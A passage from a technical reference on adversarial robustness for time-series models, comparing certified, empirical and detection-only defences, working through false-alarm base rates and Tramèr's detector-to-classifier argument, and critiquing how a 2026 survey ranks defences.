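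The paper's headline scores under PGD are 91.03% on the MIT-BIH heartbeat dataset and 83.01% on CPSC2018. Both match the geometric mean of clean accuracy and the average accuracy under PGD for perturbation limits up to 0.1, so neither is an accuracy under a single attack. For MIT-BIH, the paper gives a range up to 0.3, and the same calculation over that whole range produces only 77.9%. The 91.03% score leaves out the limits of 0.2 and 0.3, where accuracy fell to 53.28% and 23.24%.

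The constrained layers also don't account for most of CASLCNet's resistance to attack on MIT-BIH. By the same measure, it scored 53.04% there without adversarial training, below the 71.18% of DenseNet, an ordinary network with no defence. On CPSC2018, it scored 46.76% without adversarial training, against 22.22% for the best ordinary network. Adversarial training added more than 35 percentage points to CASLCNet's score on each dataset.

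## What a detection-only defence promises

A detection-only defence flags suspicious inputs and leaves the operator to decide what to do next. According to Abdu-Aguye, the operator can decline to classify a flagged input, or trace its source and take action there.

### Detection metrics and the base rate

Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of altered inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unaltered inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen altered input scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

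None of these figures measures classification accuracy, because none of them involves the correct label. A detector could catch 95% of attacks on the wearable even if the classifier it protects labels every window "walking".

The three figures also don't depend on how common attacks are, but the operator's workload does. Suppose the wearable's detector has a false-positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 95%, and an attacker alters 10 of the day's 67,500 windows. The detector flags about 9.5 of the altered windows and about 3,375 of the other 67,490, so only about 0.3% of its roughly 3,384 alarms are real.

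For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.014%, or one unaltered window in 7,100. That rate would also be hard to verify, because even with no false alarms in a test, the engineer would need about 21,000 independent unaltered windows to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

Requiring three flagged windows in a row before raising an alarm would cut false alarms to about eight a day if false flags were independent. But neighbouring windows share half their readings, and an unusual movement can last several windows, so the real number would be higher. The rule could also miss an attacker who alters only 64 readings, because that may affect just two windows.

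Many papers report detection accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the detector classifies correctly. This figure depends on what share of the inputs are altered. In a test with equal numbers of altered and unaltered windows, the detector above scores 95%. On the wearable's actual data, a detector that never flags anything scores 99.985%.

*INTARG* tested a standard detector on a stream in which the attacker altered fewer than 10% of the time steps. The detector caught many of the attacks but also flagged many clean samples, and its F1-scores ranged from 0.018 to 0.266. For comparison, flagging every sample when 10% are altered gives an F1-score of 0.18.

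False alarms matter less when decisions are rare. A grid operator who makes one forecast a day would get about 18 false alarms a year at a false-positive rate of 5%, few enough for someone to check each one.

### What a rejection costs

If the wearable discards every flagged window, it loses 72 minutes of activity data a day at a false-positive rate of 5%, even when nobody is attacking. The lost windows may also be the important ones. A detector that looks for unusual data could well flag a fall, and a fall detector would then miss it.

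Some attackers may want their inputs to be rejected. An attacker who wants a fall to go unrecorded can add enough noise to make the detector reject the input, without having to find an adversarial example. Each of these rejections counts as a success in the detection rate, so the rate could be perfect even if attackers can very easily keep falls from being recorded.

The usual reply is that a person or a backup system can take over, which works where there is time and a sound alternative. The operators at CERN can repeat a scan, and a grid operator can fall back on the previous day's demand. It wouldn't work for the wearable at a false-positive rate of 5%, because checking 3,375 alarms a day at 30 seconds each would take 28 hours.

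A backup classifier is fast enough, but if it reads the same data, the attacker can trigger an alarm on purpose and then attack the backup. For inputs the attacker can send to the backup, the system is then no more robust than the backup itself. A backup that uses a source the attacker can't tamper with, such as a button on a separate device, avoids this problem.

### Detectors built for time series

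*Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues, 2020) proposed an early method for detecting FGSM and BIM attacks. The method measures how complex and chaotic each series is, learns which values are normal from unaltered series, and flags outliers, so it needs no adversarial examples for training. Its detection accuracy reached 97% on some UCR datasets, but the measures gave unusable values on 13 of the 85 datasets.

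Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar later replaced these measures with recurrence plots in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*. A recurrence plot is a square image that shows the difference between every pair of readings in the series. Adversarial perturbations appear in it as small specks. One standard image operation suppresses these specks and another amplifies them, and both have little effect on the plot unless the series has been altered. The detector summarises the original plot and its two processed versions in six numbers, and flags a series if its numbers fall outside the normal range.

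This detector worked on all 85 datasets and ranked above the 2020 method against FGSM, BIM, PGD and a version of BIM with momentum. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar report rankings but not detection rates or false-positive rates. False alarms would probably be common, because the outlier model, with the settings they chose, normally flags about 10% of the clean training data. At that rate, the wearable would produce 6,750 false alarms a day. In their tests, by contrast, at least half of the series were adversarial.

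In the tests of both methods, the attacker didn't know about the detector. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar leave attackers who know about it to future work.

*ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) checks whole datasets or large segments of them for attacks. One test uses a Fourier transform to find unusual frequencies across each series, and another uses a wavelet transform to find short local disturbances. The system calculates the share of series that each test flags and uses the higher one. It treats the data as clean if that share is below 13%, fully attacked if it is above 87%, and partly attacked if it is in between. If the system detects an attack, it predicts the type and picks a classifier that resisted similar attacks on similar data.

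In tests of seven attacks on each of six datasets, the system correctly reported a full attack in 40 of 42 cases. It also wrongly reported a full attack on one of the six clean datasets, BasicMotions, where the Fourier test flagged every series. The seven correct results on BasicMotions therefore mean little, since the system gives the same verdict with or without an attack. On the other five datasets, it was right in 33 of 35 cases.

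On those five datasets, the system flagged between 3.7% and 12.2% of the clean series. The 13% threshold is just above this range, and Kocal and colleagues chose it using validation data from the same datasets, so false alarms may be more common on new data. Smaller perturbations were harder to detect. On average, the Fourier test flagged more than 80% of attacked series when each reading could change by up to 0.1, but only 53% to 59% when the limit was 0.01.

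A threshold for a whole dataset can't catch rare attacks. Ten altered windows are about 0.015% of the wearable's day, far below 13%. Kocal and colleagues also report no attack designed to evade their detector.

### A detector for forecasting models

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, designed a detector for time-series language models used in energy forecasting. These are large forecasting models, some adapted from text models and others trained directly on time series. They accept inputs of different lengths, and the detector makes use of this:

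1. Split the input into shorter series, for example the odd-numbered and the even-numbered readings.
2. Make a forecast from each shorter series.
3. Calculate how strongly the forecasts correlate with each other.
4. Flag the input if the correlation is below a threshold set on clean data.

If an attacker has tuned the alteration to the full series, it should affect the shorter ones differently and make their forecasts disagree. The detector needs no access to the model's parameters, so it also works with commercial models such as TimeGPT, but it requires several extra forecasts for each input.

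These are some of the results against a black-box attack on the forecasting model:

| Model and data | Intended false-positive rate | Observed false-positive rate | Attacked series missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT, transformer temperature | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| TimeGPT, Illinois energy use | 0.7% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Time-LLM, transformer temperature | 1.4% | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| TimesFM, Romanian electricity use | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
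| TimesFM, Illinois energy use | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

The false-positive rate was sometimes several times the intended rate. The figures are imprecise because the tests were small. For example, the 1.5% in the first row is one series out of 66.

Some of the missed attacks were harmless. Ma and colleagues list 21 altered series that passed the detector. The attack did not increase the forecast error for seven of them, but the average error tripled for another.

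They also propose updating the threshold during use. Each accepted input's correlation replaces the oldest value in a list of recent correlations, and the threshold is the second-lowest value on the list. Every accepted input has a correlation at or above the current threshold, so the threshold can rise but never fall. In one of their tests, the update raised the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 2.9%, and the rate could keep rising over a long period.

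Ma and colleagues also ran FGSM, BIM and PGD with full access to TimesFM, and the detector missed at most 1% of the attacked series. But these attacks targeted only the forecasting model, so the result doesn't show whether random sampling protects the detector against attacks designed to evade it.

Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker who knew about the detector would still struggle, because the defender can randomly choose how long the shorter series are, which readings go into each, and which forecasts to compare. But these choices stay fixed once made, so an attacker might work them out by submitting inputs and seeing which ones the system rejects.

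The attacker may not need to know the defender's choices. In one of the paper's examples, the defender compares some or all of six pairs of forecasts, which allows only 63 combinations. An attacker could look for an alteration that keeps all six pairs in agreement, which would pass whichever combination the defender had chosen.

The only attack that Ma and colleagues present as adaptive alters 40% of the time steps instead of all of them. The detector missed 1.0% of the series altered this way, compared with 1.9% for the ordinary attack, a difference of about one series. The adaptive attack doesn't try to keep the forecasts in agreement, so this result is little evidence of how well the detector would catch an attack that does.

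A simple attack might keep the forecasts in agreement by adding the same amount to every reading. Every shorter series would rise by that amount, whichever readings it contained. If the model follows the level of its input, all the forecasts would rise together and still agree, and the operator would get a forecast that was too high. Ma and colleagues report no test of such an attack. It might do less damage than their other attacks, but random sampling wouldn't prevent it.

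### Consistency checks between sensors

A detector can also compare sensors that should agree. Suppose the wearable has two accelerometers side by side, and the detector flags a window if any pair of simultaneous readings differs by more than τ. An attacker controls only one accelerometer and alters a window that would have passed. Each original reading was within τ of the other sensor's reading, and each altered reading must be too if the attack is to go undetected. The attacker can therefore move each reading by at most 2τ.

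This limit holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the check works, but only if the attacker can't alter the second sensor's signal. An attacker who has altered the wearable's firmware could probably change both signals by the same amount, and the check would find nothing. Sensors that measure different things, such as acceleration and rotation, predict each other only roughly, so the check needs a larger tolerance, which lets the attacker make larger changes undetected.

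### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Image detectors have had more scrutiny. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten proposed detectors and concluded that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than researchers had thought. Many of the detectors missed adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use.

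Tramèr (2021) gives a more general reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proves that anyone with a robust detector could build a robust classifier from it, although the classifier might be far too slow to use.

His theorem treats the detector and classifier as one system that returns either a label or a rejection. The system is robust at an input x up to distance d if it meets two conditions:

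- It gives x itself the correct label and does not reject it.
- It gives every altered version within distance d either the correct label or a rejection.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything.

The new classifier receives a series x′ within d/2 of the original x. If the detector accepts x′, the classifier returns its label. Otherwise, it searches all series within d/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that series' label.

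The answer is always correct, for these reasons:

1. If the detector accepts x′, the label is correct, because x′ is within d of x.
2. If it rejects x′, the search will find something, because x itself is within d/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x.
3. Any series the search finds is within d/2 of x′, and x′ is within d/2 of x. By the triangle inequality, the series is within d of x, so if the detector accepts it, its label is correct.

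Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The third step requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, under which a direct route is never longer than a detour. L2, L-infinity and Wasserstein distances obey it, but DTW doesn't. For example, if x = (0, 1, 1, 2), y = (0, 1, 2, 2) and z = (0, 2, 2, 2), the DTW distance is 0 from x to y and 1 from y to z, but √2 (about 1.41) from x to z. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to DTW. But a detector that is robust for a DTW set of radius d is also robust for the L2 set of the same radius, which lies inside it, so it still implies a classifier that is robust up to an L2 distance of d/2.

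The search is the slow part because finding an accepted series within a given distance is a hard optimisation problem for a neural network, and for the wearable the search would have to cover 128 dimensions. A detector could therefore still be useful where no fast robust classifier exists.

Tramèr argues that strong detection results should surprise us as much as equally strong classification results. His construction for turning a detector into a classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, only more computation to classify each input. Nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust with extra computation alone, and there is some evidence that the main obstacle is a lack of data. He acknowledges that this isn't settled.

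**Checking published claims.** A paper that reports a false-positive rate and a miss rate makes an implicit claim about robust accuracy with detection, the share of inputs at which the whole system is robust. If the reported rates hold for every permitted alteration, this share is at least

1 − (false-positive rate + miss rate + error rate on clean data)

An AUC alone gives no useful bound, because it doesn't specify a threshold.

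Tramèr applied this check to 14 image detectors. The results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. One detector had a reported robust accuracy with detection of 75% on CIFAR-10 for alterations up to an L2 size of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy for alterations up to 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks, so their measured miss rates were too low.

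The same check works for time series. If the 97% detection accuracy from 2020 was measured on an equal mix of altered and unaltered series, the false-positive and miss rates add up to 6%. The attacks could change each reading by up to 0.1. A detector that did as well against every such change would imply a classifier that loses at most six percentage points of accuracy when each reading can change by up to 0.05. In Han's later tests at a limit of 0.1, adversarially trained classifiers lost about 30 points under the most damaging attack. The comparison is rough, because Han's figure is an average over the archive and uses a limit twice as large, but it gives reason to doubt that the detector would stay 97% accurate under an adaptive attack.

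Tramèr's proof also works for forecasting if "the correct label" becomes "a forecast within a chosen error". On the Illinois data, the detector of Ma and colleagues flagged 3.9% of clean series and missed 1% of those altered by PGD. If those rates held for every alteration up to the same maximum size, the proof would imply that a forecasting method exists that can handle any alteration up to half that size, keeping its error within the chosen limit on about 95% of the series it could already forecast that well. That would be a major result in robust forecasting, and Ma and colleagues don't claim it.

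### Detectors with certificates

Detection is a way of responding to an attack, and the evidence that it works can be a proof or a set of tests. Tramèr reports that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published a certified detector for images in 2021. On CIFAR-10, it achieved a certified robust accuracy with detection of 37% when each colour value could change by up to 8/255. For that 37% of images, a proof shows that every permitted alteration leads to either the correct label or a rejection.

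A certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 39% for changes half as large, which is close to what his theorem would predict. The 37% is a lower bound that no attack can reduce. Two empirical detectors in the same survey implied much higher robust accuracies, at least 80% for changes of 20/255 or more, but those figures depend on attacks that may have been too weak.

Tramèr also proves the converse of his theorem, that a classifier robust up to d/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to d. The detector rejects an input if the classifier labels any series within d/2 of it differently. A certified classifier makes this practical, because the certificate shows that no such series exists.

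The smoothed activity classifier can do this by rejecting every window with a certified radius below 0.6. Suppose it labels an unaltered window correctly with a radius of 1.1. Leaving aside sampling error, the guarantee then depends on the size of the alteration:

| L2 size of the alteration | What the system can return |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The correct label |
| From 0.5 up to 1.7 | The correct label or a rejection |
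| 1.7 or more | Anything |

An alteration can reduce the radius by at most its own size, so one smaller than 0.5 leaves the radius above 0.6 and can't cause a rejection. If the system accepts an altered window less than 1.7 from the original, the two windows' certified regions overlap, so both windows must have the same label. The option to reject therefore extends the protection against wrong labels from 1.1 to 1.7. But the system also rejects every unaltered window with a radius below 0.6, and an attacker can provoke rejections with alterations of 0.5 or more.

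A consistency check can also be part of a certified system. If the check lets two accelerometers differ by at most τ, an attacker who controls one can change each reading by at most 2τ without setting off an alarm. Over 128 readings, the largest possible L2 change is 2τ√128, or about 22.6τ, which is less than 1.23 if τ is below 0.054. With such a tolerance, any window that passes the check before the attack and has a certified radius of 1.23 will either keep its label or set off an alarm, however large the alteration.

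### Selective classification

A selective classifier answers only when it is sufficiently confident. Unlike a detector, it doesn't check whether someone has altered the input, so it may reject an ambiguous but genuine window and accept an altered one that it can still classify. Dong and colleagues report that Kühne and colleagues combined selective classification with adversarial training in 2022 to defend time-series models.

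Rejecting some inputs lets the adversarially trained classifier avoid some of its remaining errors, but it doesn't provide a certificate. An attacker who knows the rejection rule can look for an alteration that produces a wrong answer with high confidence, and the classifier will then accept the altered series.

A selective classifier's coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose a classifier answers 900 of 1,000 unaltered windows and gets 873 right, for a selective accuracy of 97%. Under attack, it answers only 300 of the 1,000 and gets 285 right. Its selective accuracy falls only to 95%, but the classifier now labels 285 windows correctly instead of 873.

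## Why one ranking across the three kinds misleads

Ranking defences of all three kinds by a single percentage is misleading because the percentages measure different things. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A detection rate measures how many inputs are flagged, not how many are labelled correctly. The figures also usually refer to different perturbation sets.

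### Lower bounds beside upper bounds

For one model, one test set and one perturbation set,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

With randomized smoothing, the first inequality has a small chance of failing because of sampling error.

Comparing accuracy under attack with certified accuracy provides a check on the certificates. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) attacked a certified image classifier with AutoAttack, a standard group of strong attacks, and found that accuracy stayed above the certified level at every perturbation size. Accuracy below that level would have exposed a mistake in the certificates or the code. The actual result is weaker evidence that there was no mistake, because an attack can miss the inputs whose certificates are wrong.

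Suppose an engineer tests two defences for the wearable on the same windows and the same perturbation set:

| | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 60% | 75% | Between 60% and 75% |
| Defence B | No certificate | 72% | Between 0% and 72% |

Suppose defence A has a certified accuracy of 60% and an accuracy under attack of 75%, and defence B has an accuracy under attack of 72%. A table that compares A's certified accuracy with B's accuracy under attack ranks B first, while a table that compares both under attack ranks A first. Neither ranking follows from the evidence, because the true robust accuracies could be 62% for A and 70% for B, or 70% for A and 40% for B.

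To prove that A is more robust than B, the engineer needs a lower bound for A that exceeds an upper bound for B. A better attack that reduced B to 58% would be enough. No attack could prove the reverse, because B has no lower bound above zero. If both defences are empirical, attacks can't prove either order, because both ranges start at zero. Running the same adaptive attacks on both can only make one order more plausible.

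### Correct labels and flags

A detector adds a third possible outcome. Suppose the wearable's classifier labels only 10% of attacked windows correctly, and its detector flags 82% of them. How well the whole system does depends on how far the two groups overlap:

| Of 100 attacked windows | Detector flags none of the correctly labelled ones | Detector flags all of the correctly labelled ones |
|---|---|---|
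| Flagged | 82 | 82 |
| Accepted with the correct label | 10 | 0 |
| Accepted with a wrong label | 8 | 18 |

The system therefore either flags or correctly labels between 82% and 92% of attacked windows, but the user gets a correct label for at most 10% of them.

A ranking by headline figure puts this system, at 82%, above a classifier that has no detector and labels 60% of attacked windows correctly. Which is better depends on how harmful a rejection is relative to a wrong label. If a wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and a rejection as a loss of c, the classifier's total loss over 100 attacked windows is 40, and the total for the system with the detector is between 8 + 82c and 18 + 82c. The system with the detector has the lower loss if c is below about 0.27 and the higher loss if c is above about 0.39. Between those values, the answer depends on the overlap.

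An operator who can easily repeat a measurement might set c close to zero. For a fall detector, discarding the window that contains the fall may be as bad as mislabelling it. In that case c is 1, and the system with the detector has a total loss of at least 90, compared with 40 for the classifier. False alarms on unaltered windows, which this calculation leaves out, would add to the detector's loss.

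### Mismatched sets and denominators

The ordering of the three accuracies holds only if the certificates cover the whole perturbation set and the attack stays inside it. Suppose defence A's certificates have an L2 radius of 0.5, but the attack that left its accuracy at 75% could change each of the 128 readings by 0.1, for an L2 size of up to 1.13. If every reading can change, the certificates cover changes of only up to about 0.044 per reading. The certified 60% is therefore not a lower bound against changes of up to 0.1, and A's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 75%.

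*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy with accuracy under attack for a smoothed classifier of network traffic. The attack has an L-infinity limit, while the certificates use an L2 radius of the same numerical value. Accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy in every case. The paper acknowledges that this is a consistency check and doesn't prove that the certificates cover the attack. Even the check is hard to interpret. An L-infinity limit allows many alterations that an L2 limit of the same value rules out, so accuracy under attack could have fallen below certified accuracy without any certificate being wrong.

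The two figures also have different denominators. The paper's certified accuracy is a share of all test inputs, but its robustness under attack is a share of the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 windows correctly and an attack leaves 640 of them correct. Robustness is 80% by the paper's measure, but accuracy under attack, which is usually measured over all inputs, is 64%. If certified accuracy is 62%, the gap between the two figures is 18 points by the paper's measure and 2 points when both are shares of all inputs.

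On one dataset, the paper's gap was as large as 30 points. The paper attributes this to certifying with only 200 noisy copies of each input, and notes that more copies would narrow the gap without changing the defence. A defence could therefore rise in a ranking based on certified accuracy just because its designers used more computation. Weak attacks could also explain part of the gap, because the attacker built the alterations on a substitute model and they may not have transferred well to the defended model.

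### A survey that labels each defence

In the survey *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, posted in January 2026 without peer review, Kurniawan, Putra and colleagues try to separate the three kinds. The survey covers 127 papers, 15 of them about defences. In one table, they label each defence as provable, implicit or detection-only, which makes it clear that adversarial training comes without a proof. In a second table, they compare defences under standard and adaptive attacks, and they warn in a footnote that the detector's figures are detection accuracy, not classification accuracy. They also acknowledge that perturbation limits and test protocols differed too much for a formal meta-analysis of most comparisons.

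These distinctions are useful, but the second table still puts all three kinds in the same columns. Here are its figures in order of the result under adaptive attack:

| Defence | Label | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor detector | Detection-only | 82% | 64% | Coordinated changes |
| Masked self-ensemble of Dong and colleagues | Provable | 68% | 62% | Attacks beyond the certified radius |
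| BEAT, for skeleton recordings of movement | Implicit | 78% | 61% | Averaged gradients |
| SecureSense, for activity recognition by WiFi | Implicit | 74% | 58% | Attacks that are not transformations |
| Selective adversarial training, for WiFi | Implicit | 71% | 53% | Non-selective classes |
| Adversarial training, for activity recognition | Implicit | 65% | 42% | Larger alterations and transferred attacks |
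| Han's augmentation defence | Implicit | 58% | 35% | Attacks without augmentation |

The detector ranks first, two points ahead of the self-ensemble, but its 64% does not measure how many activities the system labels correctly. The one-point difference between the self-ensemble and BEAT also means little, because the self-ensemble classifies general time series and BEAT classifies skeleton recordings.

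Kurniawan and colleagues summarise the table as a drop of 6 to 23 points under adaptive attacks, and report that certified methods have the smallest drop. They attribute this to the fact that a certificate holds within its radius whatever the attacker does. But the attacks on the self-ensemble went beyond its radius, where the certificate guarantees nothing, so the certificate can't explain why accuracy fell only from 68% to 62%. The size of the alterations is a more likely explanation, because the survey advises testing certified defences slightly beyond the radius, and a slightly larger alteration often does only slightly more damage.

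The attacks on the adversarially trained model were also larger than those used in its training. In both cases, part of the drop may come from the larger perturbation set rather than from the attacker knowing more about the defence. A 6-point drop after a small increase in that set can't be compared with a 23-point drop after an increase of unknown size.

The drop in accuracy from standard to adaptive attacks is a poor measure of robustness. A defence that keeps 5% accuracy under both attacks has a drop of zero, and a large drop may mean only that the standard attack was weak.

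### Where the survey's figures come from

Kurniawan and colleagues call the second table a preliminary evaluation. In the table and their discussion of it, they give the type of data for each defence and briefly describe the adaptive strategy. They leave out the dataset, the attack's perturbation limit, the number of test inputs and the number of runs, and they don't say whether they ran the attacks themselves. The table also lacks the confidence intervals that their own proposed test suite requires.

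The survey gives the self-ensemble a clean accuracy of 78%, then 68% and 62% under attack. This set of results doesn't appear in the paper that introduced the method. Dong and colleagues report attack success rates, not accuracy under attack, and they tested only PGD.

The survey also credits the self-ensemble with a certified accuracy of 65–75% at an L2 radius of 0.5 on the UCR datasets. On ChlorineConcentration this isn't possible:

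1. With 1,000 noisy copies, noise of σ = 0.1 or 0.2 can certify a radius of at most about 0.25 or 0.49, so neither reaches 0.5.
2. With σ = 0.4 or more, the masked networks classified at most 60.4% of the series correctly.
3. Certified accuracy can't be higher than accuracy, so at a radius of 0.5 it was at most 60.4%.

The survey's range of 65–75% is also wrong for the CBF dataset, where it is too low. With σ = 0.4, InceptionTime with masks on continuous stretches classified all the series correctly, with an average radius of 0.979. The largest possible radius was about 0.99, so at least about 95% of the series must have had a radius of 0.5 or more.

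The survey's estimate of the loss in clean accuracy, 15–25%, is also hard to trace. Dong and colleagues' results table has no unsmoothed network for comparison, and a smoothed network that classifies every CBF series correctly can't have lost 15 points on that dataset.

The sensor detector comes from *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (2023), an earlier paper by the survey's lead author with Ohsita and Murata. Volunteers wore devices on the chest, wrist and ankle, and the attacker controlled one of the three. The detector runs a classifier on all the readings, then again without each device's readings in turn. If a class's probability is high with all the readings but much lower without the wrist device, for example, the detector raises an alarm and identifies the wrist device as suspect.

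With suitable thresholds, the detector missed fewer than 3% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 6% of clean windows. Its detection accuracy was therefore at least 94% for any mix of attacked and clean windows, well above the survey's 82% under standard attacks. The 82% may come from different thresholds or a later experiment. The 2023 evaluation counted only attacks that fooled the classifier, and it trained the attacker to fool the classifier but not to avoid the inconsistencies that trigger an alarm.

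The inventors argue that an attacker can't avoid those inconsistencies, because the attack works only if the compromised device changes the classifier's output. Like other consistency checks, this one fails if the attacker controls every device. If the survey's "coordinated" attack assumed such control, the fall from 82% to 64% also results from giving the attacker more freedom.

The survey's footnote doesn't make clear what share of attacks the detector caught, because detection accuracy also depends on how many of the test windows were altered. If all of them were, the accuracies of 82% and 64% are also the detection rates. If half were altered and the false-positive rate was 6%, the detection rates were 70% and 34%. Yet the survey suggests combining this detector with adversarial training, and advises practitioners to expect a detection rate of 85–95% from the combination.

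The 35% for the augmentation defence can't come from Han's paper, because that paper reports no adaptive attack. Kurniawan and colleagues may have run new experiments for some or all of the rows, and the figures may be accurate, but readers can't check them.

### Defences that don't fit their labels

One of the three defences that the survey's table lists as provable combines randomized smoothing with conformal prediction. It guarantees coverage (how often the set of labels it returns contains the true one), not that a single predicted label will stay the same under attack. A method that always returned every possible label would have 100% coverage but be useless, so 90% coverage can't be ranked against a certified accuracy of 60%.

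An ordinary conformal classifier scores how well each label fits the input and returns the set of labels that score above a threshold. According to *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), worst-case perturbations also make this set contain the true label far less often than the guaranteed rate. Robust versions fix this by enlarging the set. They keep a label if it could score above the threshold on at least one input that the attacker could have changed into the received one. The original input is one of these, so if the true label was in the set before the attack, it stays there. A defence described as "provable" should therefore come with a statement of what the proof covers.

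TSA-STAT, the framework based on summary statistics, is also classed as a provable defence. Its published certificate is far stronger than its proof supports, so calling it provable means only that its inventors offered a proof.

BIRD, which the survey labels detection-only, protects reinforcement-learning agents against backdoors. According to *PolicyCleanse* (2022), attackers plant backdoors during training, and the model then behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. An attacker who can alter only the inputs of an honestly trained model poses a different threat. BIRD also does more than detect backdoors. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which compares several backdoor defences, reports that BIRD reconstructs the trigger and then fine-tunes the agent to remove the backdoor. BIRD's success rate therefore can't be compared with that of the sensor detector, which checks incoming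 data and leaves the model unchanged.

Kurniawan and colleagues label CASLCNet, the electrocardiogram network with some Lipschitz-constrained layers, as implicit, their term for methods without a formal certificate, and state that it has no guarantee. But they also discuss it in their section on certified defences, where they credit it with "implicit robustness certification". The same section includes Wiedeman and Wang's decorrelative network, which they also list as having no guarantee.

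### The case for a single ranking

An engineer with room for only one defence on the wearable can choose between a certified classifier and a detector without ranking them by their headline figures. She first decides which alterations she is worried about and how much harm a rejection would do. She then works out, for each defence, a range for how many attacked windows would be correctly labelled, rejected or mislabelled.

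This sometimes gives a clear answer. If she needs proof that at least 55% of windows will keep their correct labels under every permitted alteration, defence A qualifies and B doesn't. If she only needs to resist one known attack, accuracy under that attack is the right figure to compare. Kurniawan and colleagues also organise much of their advice by need, suggesting certified methods for safety-critical medical devices and less computationally demanding implicit methods for consumer products.

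A second objection, which is strong for time series, is that certified radii can be too small to matter. The survey reports a certified radius of 0.3 to 0.5 for the self-ensemble. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over 128 readings, an L2 radius of 0.3 allows only about 0.027 per reading, while many published attacks change each reading by up to 0.1. A certified accuracy of 70% at that radius therefore does not measure how well a defence resists those attacks.

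A comparison should give certified accuracy at the size of alteration the engineer cares about, even when it is zero. A zero means that the certificates provide no evidence about whether attacks of that size succeed, so the case for the defence rests on attack results, as it would for an empirical defence. Small certified radii are a good reason not to rank certified defences first automatically, but another defence's accuracy under attack is still not a lower bound on its worst-case accuracy.

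The hardest objection to answer is that empirical defences may be stronger in practice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) stated that empirical defences achieved the best robustness of the time. That refers to robustness against strong known attacks, but empirical defences may well have higher true robust accuracy than certified ones too. Certified accuracy is often low because the proof is loose or the sample is small, and real attackers may be much weaker than the worst case.

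*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues for certificates. ℓp is a family of distances that includes L2 and L-infinity. For attackers who stay within the distance limit, a certificate ends the cycle in which a new attack breaks each new defence.

Suppose the engineer must choose between a certified defence with 40% certified accuracy and 45% accuracy under attack, and an empirical defence with 72% accuracy under strong adaptive attacks. She may reasonably prefer the empirical defence, particularly if independent researchers have tried and failed to break it. But she is then judging that those attacks came close to the worst possible, and designers of image defences have often been wrong about that. If she is wrong too, the empirical defence's true robust accuracy could be anything down to zero, whereas the certified defence's robust accuracy on the test set is at least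 40% for alterations within its radius, apart from sampling error.

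## A classification and a reporting standard

An engineer choosing between a certified and an empirical defence needs to know what each claim covers before comparing figures. The labels "provable", "empirical" and "detection-only" provide only part of this information.

### Four questions about each claim

The classification below asks four questions. It is this reference's own synthesis, not an established scheme.

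1. What is the promise? It may be the same label as before the attack, the correct label, a forecast within stated limits, a set that contains the truth at a stated rate, a correct answer or a rejection, or only a flag.
2. Which alterations does the promise cover? The answer is a perturbation set, with its distance, size and units.
3. What is the evidence? It may be a proof, a proof that can fail with a small stated probability, attacks designed for this particular defence, or a fixed list of attacks.
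4. Which system does the claim describe? It may be the network alone or the full pipeline with its preprocessing, and it may concern one window or a whole stream.

The questions apply to each claim separately because there can be several claims about a single defence. The masked self-ensemble of Dong and colleagues has a proof of robustness inside its certified radius, but the only evidence outside it is a test against one attack, PGD, so the defence takes up two rows of the table.

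| Claim | Promise | Alterations | Evidence | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked self-ensemble, inside its radius | Same label, right or wrong | L2 distance | Proof with a confidence level | Smoothed classifier, one series |
| Masked self-ensemble, outside its radius | Same label | L2 distance up to 1.00 | One fixed attack | Smoothed classifier, one series |
| Verified battery estimator | Estimate within 5% of the true charge | Noise on chosen features | Proof | Network, one window |
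| DTW-certified anomaly detector | Same alarm decision | DTW distance, limited stretching | Proof with a confidence level, but the printed radius appears too large | Smoothed detector, one window |
| TSA-STAT | Same label | Limited changes in summary statistics | Proof that, once corrected, covers only constant offsets | Classifier with added noise, one series |
| Conformal forecaster | Interval contains the truth at a chosen rate | None | Proof for exchangeable cases | Any forecaster, averaged over many cases |
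| Fine-tuned CERN classifier | Same label | Linked noise on two monitors | PGD adapted to the preprocessing | Full pipeline, one window |
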